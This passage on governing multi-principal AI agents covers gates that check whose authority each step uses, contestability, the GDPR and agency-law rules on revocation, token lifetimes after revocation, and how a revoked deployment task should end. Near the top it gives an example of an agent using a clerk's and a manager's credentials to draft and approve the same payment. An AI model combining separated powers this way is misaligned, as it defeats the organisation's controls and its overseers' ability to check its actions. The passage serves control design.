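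An agent that works for several people can also combine powers that an organisation deliberately separated. In Armesto and Kolb's example, a user may be allowed to draft one payment and approve another, but not to do both in the same workflow. An agent with both a clerk's and a manager's credentials could draft a payment as the clerk and approve it as the manager. The gate therefore has to check whose authority each step uses, as well as whether someone in the company could have approved that step.

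Surapani and colleagues say that a person should be able to limit an agent's actions in advance, trace them, and contest them afterwards. They find that few documented deployments reliably do all three. To contest a decision about the release, the engineer would need the agent's record, the version of the contract in force, the rule or estimate behind the refusal, and the name of whoever approved or narrowed the task. Someone other than the original decision-maker should hear the complaint. Until they do, the restriction should usually stay in place, except on the recovery actions, because lifting it could allow an action that can't be reversed.

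The law offers limited help with this. Article 22 of the GDPR lets people contest certain decisions that a system makes about them without human involvement, but only if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It might apply when an agent rejects a loan application, but would rarely apply when a gate blocks a code deployment.

Under the Restatement, if a principal revokes an agent's authority during a task, the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. Even then, outsiders who still reasonably believe in the agent's authority may be able to hold the principal to what the agent does. A gate can refuse the agent's next action even if the agent never reads the revocation. But the agent may already have passed permissions to sub-agents or other services, and NIST warns that some access tokens work for anyone who holds them. If a permission ends only when it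 expires, and the revocation comes at a random moment, the permission remains usable afterwards for half its lifetime on average. That is two and a half minutes for a five-minute token and 15 days for a 30-day authorisation.

The company also has to decide what state the revoked task should end in, and that depends on how far the agent has got.

| Revocation arrives | Result of stopping at once | Better ending |
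|---|---|---|
| After the selection | Production is still down | Clear the selection and hand the repair to an engineer |
| While traffic is moving to reviewed code | Some users are on each version | Finish the move, or return everyone to the last reviewed release |
| After the routing | The reviewed code stays live | Start a new task if the company wants another version |

In Zhu and Wang's system, a new contract starts a new execution, so a company can't edit the old contract while traffic is moving. But it can prepare a short recovery contract in advance that only permits restoring the last reviewed release. An engineer on night duty could then be allowed to revoke the repair and start the recovery, but not to approve a different objective.
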